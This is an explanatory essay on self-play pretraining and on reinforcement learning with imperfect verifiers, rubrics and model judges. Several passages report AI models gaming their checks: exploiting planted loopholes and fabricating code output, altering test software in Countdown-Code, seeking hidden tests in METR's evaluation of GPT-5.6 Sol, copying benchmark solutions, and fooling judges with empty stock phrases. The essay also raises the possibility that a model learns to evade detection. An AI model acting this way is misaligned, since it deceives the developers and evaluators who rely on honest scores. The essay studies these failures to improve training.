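Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, every language system so far has begun with a pretrained model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to starting from nothing, because it trains two networks that start with random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs, which a simple computer runs. The other, the learner, is trained to predict the output one byte at a time.

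The programs use a minimal language with eight instructions and ten shortcuts. In principle it can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. The learner can start from random weights because it trains with the ordinary next-token loss, which provides feedback on every byte, so it can learn before it succeeds at a whole task. The method therefore combines imitation of program output with reinforcement learning for the network that chooses the programs.

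The generator's reward can't simply be the learner's difficulty, because a program that outputs random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that fit what the learner has recently been able to learn. If $\theta_e$ are the learner's weights in round $e$, the reward for an output $y$ is

$$r(y) = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y; \theta_e),\; P \odot (\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e) \right\rangle\right|$$

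Here $L$ is the learner's loss on $y$, $\theta_{e/2}$ are its weights from halfway through training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight according to the optimiser's step size. The reward is large when the weight changes since the halfway point have strongly affected the loss on this sequence. It is small for sequences the learner already predicts well, which have almost no gradient, and for random bytes, whose gradient is unrelated to those changes. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it also rewards sequences that the learner has recently become worse at, which might help it relearn what it has forgotten.

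By round 512, the generator had written a program that outputs the Fibonacci numbers (modulo 256, since each output is one byte). Random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find such a program. A sample of 164 million random programs produced arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones.

They then tested the learner on data it had never trained on, including text, images, speech, music and DNA. As computing power $C$ increased, its loss followed

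$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

with a separate floor $E$ for each kind of data. Training on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly, so the generator's choices mattered. The learner could also work out some simple rules from examples in its input. It learned to reverse strings almost perfectly and to add numbers, while learners that had trained on random programs showed little sign of this.

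This is good evidence that something useful can emerge without human examples, but the result is far from a capable language model. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, at most half the size of those that learned chess from Lichess games. The exponents $\alpha$ were similar to those for training on real data, so the loss approached its floor at a similar rate, though it did not necessarily become as low. Compared with a learner trained on artificial grammars, this one did worse on text and code but better on images and sound. Nobody has yet tested whether such a model would be a better starting point for reward training.

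People also had a small influence on the training. The researchers chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate using English text and DNA, though neither network trained on them. More fundamentally, a computer running programs on random input can produce the Fibonacci sequence but can't determine what the capital of France is. Cowsik and colleagues therefore suggest that self-play might continue from a pretrained model once useful human data becomes scarce, rather than replace human data altogether.

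## Imperfect checkers and tasks without an exact check

A Go program that wins under Tromp-Taylor rules has achieved the goal of the game, because the score defines winning. A test suite checks only some of the behavior a correct program must have. Code that passes the tests is probably correct, but training makes the model more likely to write any code that passes, including incorrect code.

### When a third of the rewards are wrong

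Verifier errors distort rewards most on hard tasks, where the model has the most left to learn. Suppose a coding model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a hard task, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of the failures and wrongly reject 5% of the successes. In 10,000 attempts there are 200 successes, of which 190 pass, and 9,800 failures, of which 98 pass. So 98 of the 288 rewarded attempts, or 34%, are wrong. With the same tests on an easier task where half the attempts succeed, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

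This need not ruin the training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is right. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct attempts that pass, FPR is the share of wrong attempts that pass, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Here $J = 0.95 - 0.01 = 0.94$ and $\sigma \approx 0.167$. A correct attempt gets an average advantage of about +5.5, and a wrong one about −0.11. The 98 lucky failures do become more likely, but the other 9,702 become less likely, and if the lucky ones have nothing in common, their effects mostly wash out.

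In this idealised model, training eventually leads to correct answers if $J$ is positive, and the checker's errors only slow it down. If $J$ is zero, the AI learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse.

Experiments with artificial noise suggest that training can tolerate some checker errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is multiplied by $1-2p$. With a fifth of the groups inverted, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with accurate tests, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. Corrupting individual attempts or single test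 results at a rate of 10% lowered the score by three to five points, but most of these comparisons used only one or two runs.

The type of error a checker makes also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which Rad and colleagues held $J$ at 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without noise, 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives, and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives.

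### From loophole to habit

If the 98 wrong programs that passed were all lookup tables, the verifier's initial error rates would stay the same, but its errors would no longer be random, because a lookup table passes every time.

The formula for the best policy under a penalty for leaving the base model shows the effect, with $r$ as the average reward for each kind of attempt. With $\beta = 0.1$ and random errors, the share of correct programs rises from 2% to 99.6%. With lookup tables, correct programs reach only 55%, while the tables rise from about 1% of attempts to 45%. The false-positive rate in the lookup-table case rises from 1% to more than 99%, although the tests are unchanged. A developer who watched only the reward might well wrongly prefer the run with lookup tables, because its reward is 97%, compared with 95% in the run with random errors.

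A false positive is a checker's mistake about one attempt. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward while defeating the purpose of the task, and it becomes a training problem when the model can repeat it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which built a test environment for studying reward hacking, counts any attempt that passes the check without truly solving the task as a hack. This definition is easy to measure but includes accidental passes. An increase in such attempts as training continues is better evidence of hacking.

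In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. One version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with the accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

The two words did such different damage because they came with different habits. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", the average score a perfect checker gives to attempts containing a pattern. Common patterns that went with bad work led to collapse, while common patterns that went with good work led to a plateau, where the score stopped rising too early.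 Rare patterns that went with bad work usually faded before the model could learn to exploit them.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the results of training poorly. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse, presumably because this taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

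False negatives did less harm than false positives. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because the Qwen model switched to Chinese and the other model learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

Models also find loopholes other than planted trigger words. In *Countdown-Code*, the model solves number puzzles but can alter the software that tests its answers. Gupta and Joshi found that two of eight models learned to cheat through reward training alone. They also trained six models to imitate worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of the reward training that followed, and then largely stopped solving the puzzles. So a model can learn to cheat from very few examples in another model's answers.

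But a model does not always learn to exploit a checker's flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on Python problems whose original tests let some wrong programs through. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by 0.2 points, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Presumably, the wrong programs that passed had no common trick for the model to learn.

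A checker's errors can also harm a model's performance outside the training task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model trained on mathematics with a noisy checker fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a science benchmark, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. The noise was artificial, so this is evidence about bad rewards in general, not about a model that has learned to cheat.

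### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

People find most hard-to-notice verifier errors only by reading the tests. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three experts had reviewed every task before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the full set. The full set's share could be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

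Most of these flaws produce false negatives. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality beyond what the description covers. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

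A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The unfair tests thus reward memory over programming skill. Some tests in the same benchmark make the opposite error and accept wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

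OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human judgement put the share at 27.4%, and engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks put it at 34.1%. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because a broken task can still be solvable.

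The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, the broken tasks they passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of this, but the pipeline put only 4.1% of the tasks in that category. On other broken tasks, the models may have guessed the unstated requirements or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

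Both audits concern benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from the same kind of material, and a test that scores a finished model's answers incorrectly would do the same during training.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools, for instance by obtaining information about hidden tests.

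| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating.

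These results come from an evaluation, so they can't establish that reward training taught the model to cheat. METR believes the wording of the tasks and prompts also has an effect. It concludes, fairly reassuringly, that the cheating was obvious enough to catch. However, a later model that cheats less might have become more honest or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR argues that a test before release cannot distinguish the two.

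### What better checking costs

The easiest defence against a lookup table is to hide some tests, since a model can't list values it doesn't know. SWE-bench already does this, but METR's findings show that a capable agent may look for the hidden tests, so developers also have to separate the agent from the software that grades it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which securing the graders for tool-using agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. However, developers have to repeat this work for each new kind of environment.

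Adding tests also catches more wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, eightyfold, models' scores fell by as much as 29%. Language models can easily write extra tests, but in one audit 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak ones rejected the correct solution. Repairing only the worst sets of tests takes less work. One study sampled 16 programs per task to find these sets, and fixing 18 of them removed about half of the false positives.

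If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can compensate. With a false-positive rate $\rho_0$ and a false-negative rate $\rho_1$, Cai, Wang and colleagues replace the reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If a checker passes 1% of wrong attempts and fails 5% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.053 for a pass and −0.011 for a fail, so a correct attempt averages exactly 1. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so it has to be applied after that step. The correction doesn't help with lookup tables, because it gives every pass the same value and a table passes every time. The gains with real checkers are small, between 1.2 and 2.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

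Formal proofs leave much less room for error, but someone still has to check the statements being proved. An audit of five Lean benchmarks flagged 4,833 possible faults. Most everyday tasks also have no formal statement.

Another option is to check the reasoning as well as the answer, which would catch the model that adds up the wrong numbers and still gets 77. For ordinary text, this requires another language model, which the learner can exploit, as DeepSeek found with its step grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that graded its steps, where 43% of the apparent improvement disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's answers without changing their content. In another experiment, using a step grader as the only reward cut a small model's score on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. The grader did not cause such a drop when the system used it only for problems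 on which every attempt had failed, where ordinary rewards give the model nothing to learn from.

People are still the best auditors of goals they set themselves, but they are expensive. OpenAI's two audits required at least 800 and 1,400 individual reviews just to check the tests. Reward training produces too many attempts for people to review, but occasional accurate checks can help a lot. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed. Where training had collapsed, they needed the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept the phrases that the faulty checker rewarded, and learned to combine them with correct work.

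### Rewards without an exact check

A question in medicine or economics may have a reference answer of two sentences. Correct replies could use entirely different words, so a program that compares text will reject most of them. A generative verifier is a language model that reads the reply and the reference and judges whether they agree.

Su, Yu and colleagues (*Crossing the Reward Bridge*, 2026) set the reward equal to the verifier's probability that a reply matches the reference answer, so a reply with an 80% probability gets 0.8 instead of 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, using a verifier of the same size, and the trained model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. The margin partly reflects the smaller model's practice on this type of question, since the larger one is a general-purpose assistant. The method worked with reference answers from experts, web users and other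 language models, and the gains extended to seven benchmarks outside the training data.

A verifier can still be easy to fool even when it has a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which several judges approved replies that were just a stock phrase with no content. They also describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs turned into such a phrase.

A developer can also drop the verifier and reward the model for the probability it gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Good reasoning should make the reference answer likely. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, one such score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a verifier model and 61% for fixed rules. However, the score is still too low for correct answers that are worded unusually.

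Many tasks have no reference answer at all. For these, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. Say a patient describes a sudden, severe headache. A rubric might give five points for advising urgent care, three for asking about medication and two for not claiming a certain diagnosis. If $c_j$ is 1 when a reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the number of points, the reward is

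$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A reply that meets the first and third criteria earns 0.7. The criteria work somewhat like unit tests, except that a language model judges whether each one is met. They also allow partial credit, which a single verdict would not.

Grading with a rubric can fail because the judge misreads a reply or because the rubric omits something that matters. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a weak judge of medical answers credited 10.3% of unmet criteria. The model learned to exploit these errors during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that it had not met rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented that rise. But when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric, apparently at the expense of qualities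 the rubric omitted, and a more accurate judge could not have fixed this.

Much of the work is therefore in writing good criteria. Models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without reference answers. So rubrics work best where an expert has already written a good answer, which reduces their advantage over a generative verifier.

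In the most flexible design, a model judges the whole reply without a list or reference, relying only on its own knowledge. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Is the judge a new ceiling?

Demonstrators limit how well a model trained by imitation can do, and a judge might limit a model trained on rewards in the same way. If the judge can't tell an excellent answer from a good one, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the excellent one.

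However, how far the learner can improve depends on how well the judge can tell good attempts from bad ones, especially those made late in training, rather than on the judge's own skill at the task. Toner points out that she is a terrible designer but can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Su and colleagues' verifier could likewise guide a model to outperform much larger ones, though the verifier had the reference answers.

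Plesner and colleagues compared two judge models that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The policy, Qwen3 8B, started at a score of 0.487 and reached 0.900 when trained on the results of running the tests. It reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the policy's size. Each judge's result comes from a single run, and the judges may differ in more than accuracy. Still, the policy improved a good deal with the smaller judge and then seems to have been limited by it, which is consistent with a ceiling on what the policy could learn from that judge.

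This ceiling can also fall as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from the weakest models but 17% of those from the strongest. Better models make subtler mistakes. If such a judge accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, $J$ would drop from 0.58 to 0.07 and learning would nearly stop, even if all the errors were random. The study did not train the models on these judgements, so it is still an open question whether this happens during training.

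In practice, the errors don't seem to be random. In another experiment, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than when it started, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. A judge that is right 81% of the time on both good and bad answers has a $J$ of 0.62, so the theory for random errors predicts slow improvement. The decline suggests that the model learned what the weaker judges got wrong.

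### Does skill in mathematics and code carry over?

Developers would need fewer judges if practice on checkable tasks also made models better at tasks without an exact check. Toner thinks some of this already happens. Models seem to have learned from mathematics and code to go back and try again when they notice a mistake, and to split a problem into parts. Both skills are useful almost anywhere. Researchers had already found that adding code to the pretraining text improved logical reasoning on other subjects.

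Her examples from finished products are harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, may show that skill in mathematics carries over to research. But OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, so it may show only that developers found a way to reward browsing. The same doubt applies to nearly any commercial model, since its developer has usually also trained it on human preferences.

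The more controlled results, such as the gains in mathematics from practice at board games, mostly concern transfer between tasks that both have a right answer. Su and colleagues' model did well on benchmarks it had not trained on, but those also have reference answers. The bloated code that Karpathy got from coding agents gives some reason to doubt broader transfer. If rewards for working code don't produce elegant code, they probably won't produce elegant essays either. But making code work can conflict with making it elegant, while sound reasoning doesn't conflict with good legal advice in that way.

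A direct test would train one copy of a model on mathematics and code, leave another without that training, and have specialists grade legal memos or policy advice from both without knowing which copy wrote each one. Replacing the specialists with a model judge would be much cheaper, but it would bring back the problem the test is meant to avoid. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that trained against a reasoning judge and won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. It won largely by producing text that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard.

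Toner guesses that automatic checks will spread to a small proportion of the tasks people care about, and that the resulting models will then need only modest, hand-made sets of examples for many of the rest, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per field. She is unsure how broad each field could be, which greatly affects how much human work is needed. A single set of examples for "be a personal assistant" would be manageable, but separate sets for booking flights, arranging meetings and every other errand would require almost as much human work as the automatic checks were supposed to save.
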